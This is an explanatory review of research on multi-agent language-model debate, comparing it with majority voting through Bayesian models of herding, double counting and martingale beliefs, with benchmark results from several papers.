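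The error is in one step of the proof. Hu and colleagues correctly show that set A gives better odds on the true concept than it would without its good response. They then conclude that A gives better odds than B, which does not follow unless the remaining responses are equally favourable in both sets. They do prove that adding a strongly consistent response to a fixed set raises belief in the true concept. In the example, the good response triples the odds from the responses alone, from 0.06 to 0.19. To outweigh the other two responses, it would have to favour the true concept by more than 16 to 1.

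Even this weaker result doesn't guarantee better answers when there are more than two concepts. An agent might give 10% to the true concept, 80% to a nearly correct one and 10% to a bad one. If the concepts have accuracies of 90%, 85% and 10%, the agent's overall accuracy is 78%. It then reads a response whose probabilities under the three concepts are in the ratio 100:20:95. The response is strongly consistent with the true concept, and belief in that concept rises from 10% to 28%. But belief in the bad concept also rises, to 27%, while belief in the nearly correct one falls to 45%, so accuracy drops to 66%. Hu and colleagues separately present a lemma that accuracy increases with belief in the true concept, but they don't account in the proof for how the rest of the agent's belief is divided.

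Whether a lone good response prevails depends on how strongly it favours the truth and on the responses opposing it. A proof that the other agents can check might have a Bayes factor in the thousands, while a bare assertion might have one barely above 1. The model of debate in *When Debate Helps* accounts for this by adding evidence from verifying each candidate answer to the number of agents proposing it.

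Experiments with logic puzzles gave similar results. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of language models work out which characters in a puzzle always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. Pressure from the majority suppressed independent correction, although effective teams did overturn a mistaken consensus. Sound reasoning was the strongest predictor of improvement. This is roughly what we would expect if good arguments carry extra weight but a majority can still outweigh them.

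### From better agents to a better vote

The proof of the majority-vote theorem relies on the amplification theorem and adds problems of its own. According to the proof, a correct seed raises the agents' average accuracy in the next round, accuracy rises again in every later round, and the final vote is therefore more accurate than the first.

The amplification theorem compares two sets of responses that agents might read in the same round, but the new proof requires a comparison between one round and the next. It also requires a seed in every round, whereas the assumptions provide one only at the start. An agent that reasoned well alone may abandon its reasoning after reading six bad responses, which would remove the seed.

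The more serious problem is the comparison with voting. Hu and colleagues treat the accuracy of the first majority vote as equal to the average accuracy of the individual agents, apart from "minor discrepancies" that become negligible in large groups. But the difference between these accuracies is the whole benefit of voting. If seven independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, a gap of 11 percentage points. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% and the gap approaches 40 points.

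Suppose that debate raises each of the seven agents' accuracy from 60% to 65% and leaves them unanimous. The group's answer is then right 65% of the time, whereas a vote before the debate would have been right 71% of the time. Even if its earlier steps were sound, the proof would show only that accuracy after debate is higher than the first vote's accuracy minus the discrepancies. That can be true even when debate lowers the group's accuracy by six points, as it does here.

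Debate could still beat a vote. Ideal reasoners who debate do better than a vote when some agents are more reliable and the others know it, and the latent-concept formula gives the same result when better reasoning produces a larger Bayes factor. But the size of the gain has to be measured. Yoa and colleagues cite the theorems in support of a "corrective regime" in which debate helps, but their own analysis assumes, rather than derives, that seeing a seed raises an agent's accuracy by at least some fixed amount. An experimenter could check this assumption.

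### Results with seven judges

Hu and colleagues tested debate on six sets of judging tasks. On the BIG-Bench questions, models judge whether statements about sport are plausible. On JudgeBench and LLMBar they pick the better of two responses, and on TruthfulQA they pick the true answer from three. MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything involve images. In each group, seven copies of one model debated for up to ten rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. The table gives the accuracy of debate minus that of a majority vote, in percentage points.

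| Model | BIG-Bench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | TruthfulQA | MLLM-Judge | JudgeAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +0.8 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (a vision version for images) | −4.4 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.8 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 | not tested | not tested |

Debate did better in 15 comparisons and worse in six, with one tie. The average gain over all 22 was 0.3 points. Gemini, the most accurate of the four models on nearly every task, gained on all six tasks, by 2.1 points on average. The other three models lost 0.4 points on average.

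Most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Gemini's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 77.75% ± 2.35 to 81.83% ± 2.18, and Llama's on BIG-Bench fell from 81.80% ± 2.39 to 74.00% ± 2.72. Hu and colleagues label these margins as standard errors, but they match the size of 95% confidence intervals. If we treat the vote and the debate as separate samples, only three differences in the table exceed their combined margin: Gemini's gain on LLMBar and the losses of Llama and Qwen on BIG-Bench. Both methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might detect smaller effects. But the LLMBar margins correspond to about 1,200 independent judgments, while the paper lists 419 items. With 419, each margin would be about four points, and the evidence for Gemini's gain would be weaker.

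Hu and colleagues suggest that debate helps most on complex tasks where the first answers vary, and little on simple ones such as BIG-Bench, where most agents agree from the start. That would explain a gain near zero, but not a loss of nearly eight points, which is the opposite of what the majority-vote theorem predicts. The experiment can't show which of the theorem's assumptions failed, though independence is an obvious candidate because the agents were seven copies of one model.

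Hu and colleagues also tested adversarial debate with Gemini, in which agents argue for opposing sides and a judge decides. It was less accurate than a majority vote on all five tasks where they tried it, with 60.65% against 66.13% on JudgeBench. They suspect that this format gives wrong arguments an equal chance to persuade. The latent-concept model suggests a related reason, which is that when an agent argues for a side because it was instructed to, its position is no evidence of what it would otherwise have concluded.

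Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Yoa and colleagues tested Gemini-2.0-Flash on 500 mathematics problems. A single agent scored 80.0%, a vote among seven agents scored 86.4%, and a two-round debate between three agents scored 74.8%. On a harder set, GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% with debate and 84.7% with a vote. The vote used more agents than the debate in both cases, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reading other agents' answers.

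### Knowing when to stop

Ten rounds of debate between seven judges take a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early. After each round, they count how many judges are right on each question in a dataset and fit a distribution to these counts. A binomial distribution would describe the counts if judges had the same chance of being right on every question, but a Beta-Binomial distribution lets that chance vary. A mixture of two Beta-Binomials can represent a dataset on which the judges mostly succeed on some questions and mostly fail on others.

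The rule compares the fitted distribution of the judges' accuracy with the one from the previous round, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. The debate ends when this gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. In the tests this happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten.

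Applying the rule means counting correct judges, which requires knowing the right answers. Someone could use it on a labelled sample to choose the number of rounds for similar questions, but not to decide when to end a debate on a question whose answer nobody knows.

A stable distribution can also be inaccurate. With Llama on BIG-Bench, the stopping rule ended the debate after seven rounds at an accuracy of 73.7%, about eight points below a vote on the judges' initial answers. On JudgeBench, the initial answers were widely spread, but within two rounds the judges were either all right or all wrong on most questions. Some questions must therefore have started with at least one correct judge and ended with none. Unanimous wrong answers are as stable as unanimous right ones, and more rounds may only entrench them. When *Who Convinced Whom?* extended debates to twelve rounds, agreement became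 increasingly persistent, and the agents were more likely to be right or wrong together than agents that had reconsidered alone.

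## The view that debate locks in the majority's answer

The formula behind the hopeful view also predicts herding. An agent weighs a concept by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses it has read, so a response that many agents repeat enters the product many times. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu use this to argue that debate tends to settle on whatever most agents thought at the start. They offer one theorem about groups of identical agents, one about similar responses and one about shared misconceptions.

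### Why the leading concept stops changing

Theorem 5.1 concerns a debate between n copies of one model. In each round, one concept is the most probable given the question and the latest responses. According to the theorem, the chance that this leading concept changes in the next round falls to zero as n grows.

The proof relies on each of the n responses adding a factor to the formula, while the concept's prior and its fit to the question contribute only two fixed factors. Copies that read the same prompt draw their responses from the same distribution. In a large group, the product is therefore largest for the concept under which such responses have the highest average log-probability, and that concept's lead over the others grows exponentially with n. All the agents read the same responses, so they all infer the same concept.

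The published proof covers only this agreement within one round, but one more step extends it to later rounds. Agents who are nearly certain of a concept write their next responses according to it. As long as no two concepts generate the same mix of responses, a large sample generated by one concept fits that concept better than any other. The leading concept therefore leads again in every later round.

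For example, suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time under the true concept and 20% under an erroneous one. If it gives the true concept 60% of the weight, it is right 56% of the time alone. In a large group, debate makes every copy nearly certain of the true concept, and accuracy rises to 80%. If the model gives the true concept only 40% of the weight, debate lowers accuracy from 44% to 20%. In both cases, a majority vote before the debate would have given the same answer as one after it.

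Debate made the group's vote worse in Wynn and colleagues' tests on common-sense questions, which could not happen if debate only locked in the first majority. The formula allows for this because agents herd on a concept and not directly on an answer. Suppose that the true concept produces the right answer 95% of the time and the erroneous one 40% of the time, and that the model gives them weights of 25% and 75%. In a large group, 54% of the first answers are right, so a majority vote would be right. But each wrong answer is 12 times as likely under the erroneous concept as under the true one, while each right answer is only 2.4 times as likely under the true concept, so the agents settle on the erroneous concept. Only 40% of their next answers are right, and the vote is then wrong. A separate experiment would be needed to find out whether this happened in Wynn and colleagues' debates.

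### Repetition and dissent

Theorem 5.2 applies to any agent that reads many similar responses, even if the agents are different models. Suppose m of the responses fit a concept θ′ better than any other concept, and the number of other responses is fixed. As m grows, the agent's next response comes to depend on θ′ alone.

The proof treats the m responses as exact duplicates of one response, z′. Compared with θ′, every rival concept θ then has an extra factor in its weight:

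(P(z′ | θ) / P(z′ | θ′))^m

The fraction is less than 1, so the factor shrinks towards zero as m grows. The question and the dissenting responses contribute fixed factors, which the duplicates eventually outweigh. If the question and the dissent together favour the true concept by 100 to 1, and each copy of z′ favours the error by 2 to 1, seven copies are enough to make the error more probable, because 2⁷ is 128.

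An ideal reader who knew the seven responses were copies would count them once and still favour the true concept by 50 to 1. The formula has no term for where a response came from, so it gives seven copies as much weight as seven independent responses.

*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes discounting each suspect response by raising its probability to a power α between 0 and 1. With α at one half, it would take 14 copies instead of seven to outweigh the truth in this example. The discount slows the majority's takeover but doesn't prevent it if the majority is large enough.

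### When agents share a misconception

Estornell and Liu illustrate a shared misconception with a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads", which is about West Virginia. Several models connect the song with West Virginia but treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, so they all give the same wrong answer and none of their peers can correct them.

According to Theorem 5.4, the agents' average accuracy at the end of a debate falls as m, the number of agents who share a misconception, rises. The proof treats an agent with the misconception as an agent without it that has also read an invisible message supporting the error. This message adds a factor to the formula that is largest for the erroneous concept, so these agents are more likely to write responses that fit the error. Each such response moves every agent that reads it further towards the error.

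The theorem compares debates with different numbers of mistaken agents, not debate with voting. A vote also becomes less accurate as more voters share a mistake. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect poor results when many agents share a mistake, but not a reason to expect debate to do worse than a vote. Adding agents is unlikely to help in either case, as Estornell and Liu point out, because models trained on similar data tend to share misconceptions.

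### Counting the same vote again

Double counting can make agents more certain of the majority's answer than the evidence justifies. Suppose an agent with no opinion of its own reads the answers of five independent peers, each right 60% of the time on a two-option question. Three answer A and two answer B. Two of the votes for A cancel the votes for B, and the remaining vote gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so the agent should be 60% sure of A. If it reads this 3–2 vote in five successive rounds and counts it as new evidence each time, its odds rise to 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, and its confidence to 88%, though A is still right only 60% of the time.

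Confidence can grow faster in a real debate, because the vote may not stay at 3–2. If the two dissenters join the majority after the first round, the agent next reads a 5–0 vote. Counting those answers as five new pieces of evidence would raise its confidence from 60% to 92%, and another round would raise it to 99%.

Economists studied this error in people long before anyone studied it in language models. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call it persuasion bias, which means failing to account for repetition in what one hears. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. In the standard debate protocol, every agent has the same readers, so no agent gains extra influence from its connections. If each agent read only some of the others, an agent with many readers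 could sway the group without being more reliable.

In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who choose in sequence and see all the earlier choices. Their naive observers assume that each earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private information, ignoring that the chooser also saw others' choices. If 100 people in a row go to restaurant A, a naive observer infers 100 pieces of private information in its favour, while a rational observer recognises a cascade and infers only two.

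The error compounds even if people announce their exact beliefs. The second person's belief already includes the first person's signal, so a naive third person counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. In Eyster and Rabin's main simulation, naive observers end up fully confident of the wrong answer about 11% of the time, although rational observers with the same signals would eventually learn the truth. A naive belief above 50% also tends to rise further, because later observers count the evidence behind it again.

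The agents in Estornell and Liu's model make a similar mistake. They reread the question in each round and use only the latest responses, so they don't count the same vote five times. But they treat those responses as independent, even though each agent read the previous round's responses before writing its own. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) describe another way this can happen, which they call data incest. An agent's observation changes the group's shared belief, and the agent later combines that belief with its original observation as if the two were independent.

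### Three causes of a wrong consensus

A group can agree on a wrong answer for several reasons, which are hard to tell apart from outside. Perfectly rational agents can do so if their messages are too coarse to convey what they know, as in an information cascade. Agents can also count the evidence they share more than once, or start with the same mistake.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Confidence in the consensus | Possible remedy |
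|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse messages | Some evidence never reaches the other agents | As high as the shared evidence justifies | Share the evidence and reasoning |
| Double counting | Agents treat repeated answers as new evidence | Too high, and rising without new evidence | Count each independent answer once |
| Shared error | Agents begin with the same misconception | Often too high from the start | Add outside evidence or agents without the misconception |

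Confidence helps to separate the first two causes. Eyster and Rabin show that someone who starts undecided between two options and updates rationally will end up at least 99% sure of the wrong one at most about 1% of the time. Rational herds can often be wrong, but then their members can't be very confident on average. So coarse messages alone can't explain a group that is often both confident and wrong.

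A more direct test is to give one model all the evidence that the group holds. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses these full-information controls to separate information lost in communication from failures to select and use evidence. Models sometimes had difficulty even with complete messages, so better communication doesn't guarantee a better answer.

Coarse messages are a less likely cause in ordinary debate, because every agent reads the same question. *PACE* (2026) notes that communication therefore can't add information about the answer. When the experimenters divided the evidence among agents, the agents disclosed all the private criteria they needed in only 6% of items, and the group then tended to stay with a decoy answer. More discussion would have fixed this only if the agents had also disclosed more.

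There is evidence for both of the other causes. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) measures how often agents succeed or fail on the same questions. Agents built on the same family of models often succeeded or failed together, which suggests that they share blind spots. Debate often made this correlation stronger than it was when agents answered independently. Both effects varied by subject, and the correlations were much stronger on the factual knowledge tests TriviaQA and TruthfulQA than on grade-school mathematics. Some of the agreement after a debate therefore comes from the discussion itself. The correlation alone doesn't show that the agents double counted, though, because rational agents who pool their evidence also end up right or wrong together.

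### Eleven responses and a target answer

Estornell and Liu tested whether models echo a majority by choosing a target answer for each question and having models write 11 responses, m of which argued for the target while the rest argued for something else. Each model retried until it argued for its assigned answer. Another model then read all 11 responses and answered the question. The target was "Yes" on yes–no questions, option A on multiple-choice questions, the correct answer minus 30 on arithmetic questions and a false answer on TruthfulQA.

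The more responses favoured the target, the more likely the reader was to give it. This happened even when the target was always wrong, so a reader that saw enough confident errors tended to repeat them. The experiment bears most directly on Theorem 5.2, because it varies the number of similar responses within a single round. It can't test Theorem 5.1's prediction that the leading concept stops changing over many rounds.

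Arguably, the readers behaved sensibly. If 11 independent peers are each right 60% of the time and split 8–3 on a two-option question, the majority's answer is 88% likely to be right, so an undecided agent should follow it. The naive agent reached the same 88% by counting a 3–2 vote five times, but here the majority's five-vote lead justifies it. The readers could not have known that the responses were made to order, because the prompt described them only as coming from several other models.

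The same reply applies to agents that abandon a correct answer. If seven independent agents are each right 60% of the time, some will occasionally give up a correct answer by following the majority. Following is still the better policy, because the majority is right 71% of the time. A rising echo curve therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is too easily swayed. To show that, an experimenter would have to compare it with the curve of an ideal reader who knew how reliable and independent the peers were.

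The reply is much weaker when the debaters are copies of one model, because an 8–3 split among them may reflect only a shared misconception. Even when following the majority is rational, a vote would work just as well as debate.

*PACE* also reports that when agents imitate their peers before voting, the accuracy of the vote falls towards that of a single answer. If four of five agents copy the fifth, the group still casts five votes, but the result is only as accurate as the fifth agent's answer. How much accuracy a group loses therefore depends on whether its members follow the majority or whichever peer they read.

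### Pruning and correcting the responses

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the responses that agents read between rounds:

- **Diversity pruning** keeps the set of responses that differ most from one another, so that repeated answers have less influence.
- **Quality pruning** keeps the responses closest to the question.
- **Misconception refutation** has a model list the errors in a response, explain why they are wrong and rewrite the response with as few changes as possible.

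In theory, both kinds of pruning compare the concepts that the texts suggest. Since nobody can observe those concepts, the program compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings work poorly for arithmetic, where most calculations look alike.

Estornell and Liu tested groups of six agents over ten rounds, using GPT-3.5, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. These models, from 2023 and 2024, are far weaker than current ones. The table shows the four models' average accuracy on each benchmark, in per cent. BoolQ consists of yes–no questions about a passage, the MMLU questions are at high-school level, and MathQ consists of sums such as a·b·c + d·e·f.

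| Method | BoolQ | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MathQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 75.8 | 61.8 | 52.3 | 25.5 | 53.8 |
| Ordinary debate | 78.0 | 64.0 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 58.9 |
| Diversity pruning only | 77.5 | 59.5 | 51.5 | 36.3 | 56.2 |
| Quality pruning only | 79.0 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 36.8 | 57.3 |
| Refutation only | 77.8 | 65.5 | 56.5 | 44.0 | 60.9 |
| All three | 79.5 | 68.0 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 62.5 |

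The combination beat ordinary debate by 3.6 points on average. (The paper gives both 70% and 73% for the combination with Llama-2 on BoolQ; the table uses 70%.) But diversity pruning alone, the remedy aimed most directly at herding, did worse than ordinary debate in 13 of the 16 comparisons. With Mistral on MMLU, accuracy fell from 65% to 58%.

The theory can explain this. Removing repeated responses helps when the majority is wrong, and Estornell and Liu's theorem about diversity pruning assumes that at least half the agents share a misconception. When the majority is right, pruning discards good evidence and gives unusual mistakes more influence. A program can't detect which case applies unless it already has the correct answer.

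Refutation accounts for most of the improvement on MathQ and does better than ordinary debate on average. Unlike pruning, it has a model examine each response, which may reveal an error that no agent had noticed. This extra reasoning takes extra computation. The main comparison also doesn't include a majority vote, so it doesn't show whether debate with all three changes is better than collecting more independent answers.

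Mixing models didn't help in these tests either. With ordinary debate, all 12 mixed groups scored below six copies of the better of their two models. For example, three copies of GPT-3.5 and three of Mistral got 56% on MathQ, while six copies of GPT-3.5 got 88%. A second model may have different misconceptions, but it may also make more mistakes.

Newer methods have not solved this problem. In September 2026, Jin and colleagues still described the amplification of a wrong majority as a "systematic weakness" of debate. In their remedy, agents facing a large majority recall varied cases from earlier debates, including ones in which a similar majority was wrong.

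### Cascades among language models

Several researchers have looked for cascades in larger populations of language models. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a sequence of agents will herd after a finite number of steps with probability 1. In their design, a language model reduces a piece of text to a simple label. A separate program then combines the label with the group's shared belief using Bayes' rule and chooses an action. Later agents see the action but not the label.

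The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 model, to judge from posts whether their author was spreading hate speech. The model's labels were right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, an agent ignores its own label once the shared belief in either verdict passes 80%, because one contrary label can no longer change the decision. Two runs with different starting beliefs both ended in cascades, one of them on the wrong verdict. A more accurate model would raise the threshold and delay the cascade. Because the Bayesian program makes the decisions, the experiment shows what happens to rational agents with coarse messages. It provides little evidence about whether a language model would herd if it decided for itself.

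In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment so that language models made the choices. In the original, from 2006, people chose among unfamiliar songs, some after seeing how often others had downloaded each song. In the adaptation, each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one population the agents chose independently. In 16 others they saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and in half of those the list also put the most popular songs first. Hashemi and colleagues repeated this with 13 models, using 168,480 agents in total.

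All 13 models herded. When the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than the song's appeal to independent agents did, for every model. The models also departed from their independent choices about nine times as far as people had in the original experiment when lists were unsorted, and about four times as far when they were sorted. The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to real songs and the models read lyrics.

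In 15 of the 16 human populations, later listeners corrected early accidents of popularity, and choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal. The language models did not consistently correct them. This resembles Eyster and Rabin's naive herding, in which early signals have too much influence for later ones to overcome. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because a song has no correct rating and the agents saw only totals, so they couldn't tell how many earlier recommendations were independent.

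More capable models herded less. When the lists were sorted, models without extended reasoning moved about three times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. Results from 2023 and 2024 models may therefore overstate how strongly current models follow a majority. But herding less did not guarantee self-correction, and the agents in this experiment exchanged no arguments.

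Experimenters may be able to predict herding without running the whole group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The experimenters measured how one agent's decision depended on that number and on how many accounts it followed, then used the result to predict whether a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed. The predictions matched full simulations, but they failed when the measurement left out the number of accounts the agent followed. Experimenters could use an echo curve like Estornell and Liu's to predict herding in debate, if they measured it with the same number of peers and the same kind of question as in the debate.

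## The view that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged

In Estornell and Liu's formula, a large group of identical agents soon becomes nearly certain of one concept. Choi and colleagues use a different Bayesian update in *Debate or Vote*. In their model, if 60% of a large group give one answer at first, about 60% still give it many rounds later. In a small group the split changes at random, but an agent's chance of answering correctly stays the same on average. Any advantage the group has over a single agent must therefore come from voting.

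### Beliefs as counts

Choi and colleagues describe an agent's belief by a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. Statisticians call these numbers pseudo-counts because they work like a tally of answers the agent has already seen, although nobody gave those answers. On a question with two options, A and B, an agent with counts (3, 2) behaves as if it had seen three answers of A and two of B.

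The agent produces an answer in two steps:

1. It draws a set of answer probabilities, θ, from the Dirichlet distribution with these counts. (A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The larger the counts, the less θ varies.)
2. It draws an answer according to θ.

Averaged over the first step, the probability of each answer is its share of the total count. Agents with counts (3, 2) and (30, 20) therefore both answer A 60% of the time, but the same new evidence changes the second agent's probabilities less.

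In each round, the agent reads its peers' latest answers and its own previous answer. It adds 1 to an option's count each time that option appears. If an agent with counts (3, 2) reads four answers of A and one of B, its counts become (7, 3) and its belief in A rises to 70%.

Bayes' rule requires exactly this update when the answers are independent draws from fixed but unknown probabilities and a Dirichlet distribution describes the agent's uncertainty about those probabilities. The updated distribution is then also a Dirichlet, and its counts are the old counts plus the observed ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses the same framework for copies of one model, to study the structure of debate separately from differences between models.

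### Why the average does not move

Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer and S the total of its counts. It reads n answers, of which c are right. Its new belief is

p′ = (S·p + c) / (S + n)

Suppose the agents it reads also have an average belief of p in the right answer. The expected number of right answers is then n·p, so

E[p′] = (S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p

The belief is therefore a martingale. Bayes' rule alone guarantees only that an agent expects no change in its own confidence. The stronger claim in this theorem is that accuracy won't change on average when the right answer is fixed.

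Choi and colleagues relate the process to the Pólya urn. An urn holds three white balls and two black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportion of white balls eventually settles somewhere between 0 and 1, but across many runs its average is still 3/5, the starting proportion. Early draws matter most because each added ball makes up a smaller share of the urn than the one before.

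A debate in which everyone reads everyone is like a single urn that gains one ball per agent each round. For example, suppose A is right and five agents all start with counts (3, 2). The table shows what can happen in the first exchange.

| First answers that are right | Probability | New counts | New belief in A | Chance that a vote is then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 30% | 16.3% |
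| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 80% | 94.2% |

The average new belief is exactly 60%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Later rounds move the belief less because the five new answers are added to 10 existing counts, then 15, then 20.

### What happens to the vote

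The theorem is about individual agents, and a group's vote can behave differently. Before any debate, a majority vote of these five agents is right 68.3% of the time. If they read one another's responses once and answer again before voting, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, as calculated from the table. After four rounds it is right 65.7% of the time.

The vote becomes less accurate because the agents no longer err independently. They have all read the same five answers, so their beliefs rise and fall together. An increase in belief from 60% to 70% raises the vote's accuracy by 15.4 points, but a decrease from 60% to 50% lowers it by 18.3. In the first exchange, the vote goes from wrong to right 14.1% of the time and from right to wrong 15.6% of the time. An observer would therefore see debate correct many mistaken majorities, even though it slightly reduces the vote's accuracy overall.

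If the agents start with a 40% belief in the right answer, the effect reverses, and one exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. Debate in this model makes the vote a little more like a single agent's answer, which lowers accuracy when the majority is usually right and raises it when the majority is usually wrong.

Choi and colleagues' guarantee for a vote without debate, which requires more than K/Δ² agents, is a lower bound on the vote's accuracy. With N agents, K options and a gap of Δ between the right answer and the runner-up,

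P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

The bound approaches 1 as the group grows, but it is very loose. In the example Δ is 0.2, so the bound applies only to groups of more than 50. For 200 agents it guarantees 63% accuracy, although their vote would be right more than 99% of the time. When each agent's accuracy p is above one half, a second bound, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), applies to groups of any size. For the five agents it guarantees only 9.5%. These bounds explain why voting works in large groups, but they are of little use for groups of five and don't compare a vote before debate with a vote after it.

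### Networks and unequal agents

The martingale theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Choi and colleagues show that this holds for identical agents who all read one another, and for separate cliques of such agents. It also holds for an agent that rereads only its own answers, so in the model, reconsidering alone leaves expected accuracy unchanged, just as debate does.

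The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each reading itself and its two neighbours. All four start with counts (1, 1), and only agent 1's first answer is right. Agents 1, 2 and 4 read that answer and move to a belief of 2/5, while agent 3 doesn't and falls to 1/5. In the next round agent 3 reads itself and two agents with higher beliefs, so its expected belief rises to 1/4 and is no longer a martingale. A line of three agents breaks the condition in a similar way.

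Agent 3 can expect to gain only because it fell behind in the first exchange, so its gain does not mean that debating in a ring improves accuracy. Each agent's new expected belief is a weighted average of the old ones, with weights that depend only on how many answers the agent reads. If all the agents start with the same belief, their expected beliefs, calculated before the debate, stay equal to that belief on any fixed network. This may be why Choi and colleagues found the ring approximately neutral in their experiments.

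Unequal agents are a more serious exception. Suppose one agent has counts (18, 2) and is right 90% of the time, while the other has (1, 1) and is right 50% of the time. Each reads both answers, of which 1.4 are right on average. The first agent's expected belief falls to 88% and the second's rises to 60%, so their average rises from 70% to 74%. Debate helps here because the more accurate agent has the larger counts, so its belief changes less. If the weaker agent had the larger counts, with (10, 10) against (1.8, 0.2), the average would fall from 70% to 66%. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's pooled belief is a martingale if all agents have the same total count and read the same number of answers.

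Yoa and colleagues use the theorem's condition to guide the design of their method, in which only a leader reads peers' responses, one peer at a time and only when the leader is uncertain. They prove that the condition generally fails for the leader, so the theorem no longer guarantees that expected accuracy stays the same. As the example of the stubborn agents shows, accuracy could then rise or fall.

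### Seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting in groups of five identical agents, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models from 2024. The seven tests covered arithmetic, grade-school word problems (the GSM8K benchmark), professional medicine, formal logic, common-sense questions, choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and judging which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. The table gives average accuracy over all seven, in per cent.

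| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate on a sparse network, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The vote had the highest average for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. With Qwen, however, the vote's whole lead over two rounds of debate came from two mathematical benchmarks. The vote scored 99% on arithmetic, against 76% for debate, and 94% on word problems, against 88.7%. On the other five benchmarks, debate was 1.3 points more accurate on average, and its largest gain, on common-sense questions, was only eight questions out of 300. With Llama, the vote beat two rounds of debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

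Whether voting or debate scores higher can depend on how the experimenter extracts answers from the agents' responses. Choi and colleagues told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, and Qwen scored 94% on word problems with voting and 88.7% with debate. When they instead used Du and colleagues' extraction method, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. The ranking reversed, apparently because the older method missed many correct answers. Some of the gains that earlier papers attributed to debate may therefore come from answers that were easier for a program to extract.

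Voting and debate scored closer together with stronger models. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the vote scored 94.3% on word problems and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%. Three GPT-4 agents scored 99.7% on arithmetic by vote and 98.7% after one round of debate. On common-sense questions they scored 87.2% by vote and 87.9% after debate. When Choi and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor or programmer, two rounds of debate scored higher than the vote on medicine (84.2% to 82.4%) but lower on word problems (80.3% to 93.7%).

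### Comparisons at equal cost

The vote in these tests had a handicap, because it used only the debate's first answers. A debate spends many more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on later rounds. *PACE* calculates how many independent answers the same tokens would buy. For K agents answering T times, including the first, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the length of a response as a share of one call's prompt and response together. The first term counts the responses the agents write, and the second covers the cost of reading peers. With five agents, three sets of answers and r at one half, the debate costs as much as 35 independent answers.

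*PACE* ran such a comparison on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Debate scored 56.7%, and voting with the same amount of compute scored an estimated 58.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so the test ruled out a large advantage for debate but could not distinguish equal accuracy from a modest loss.

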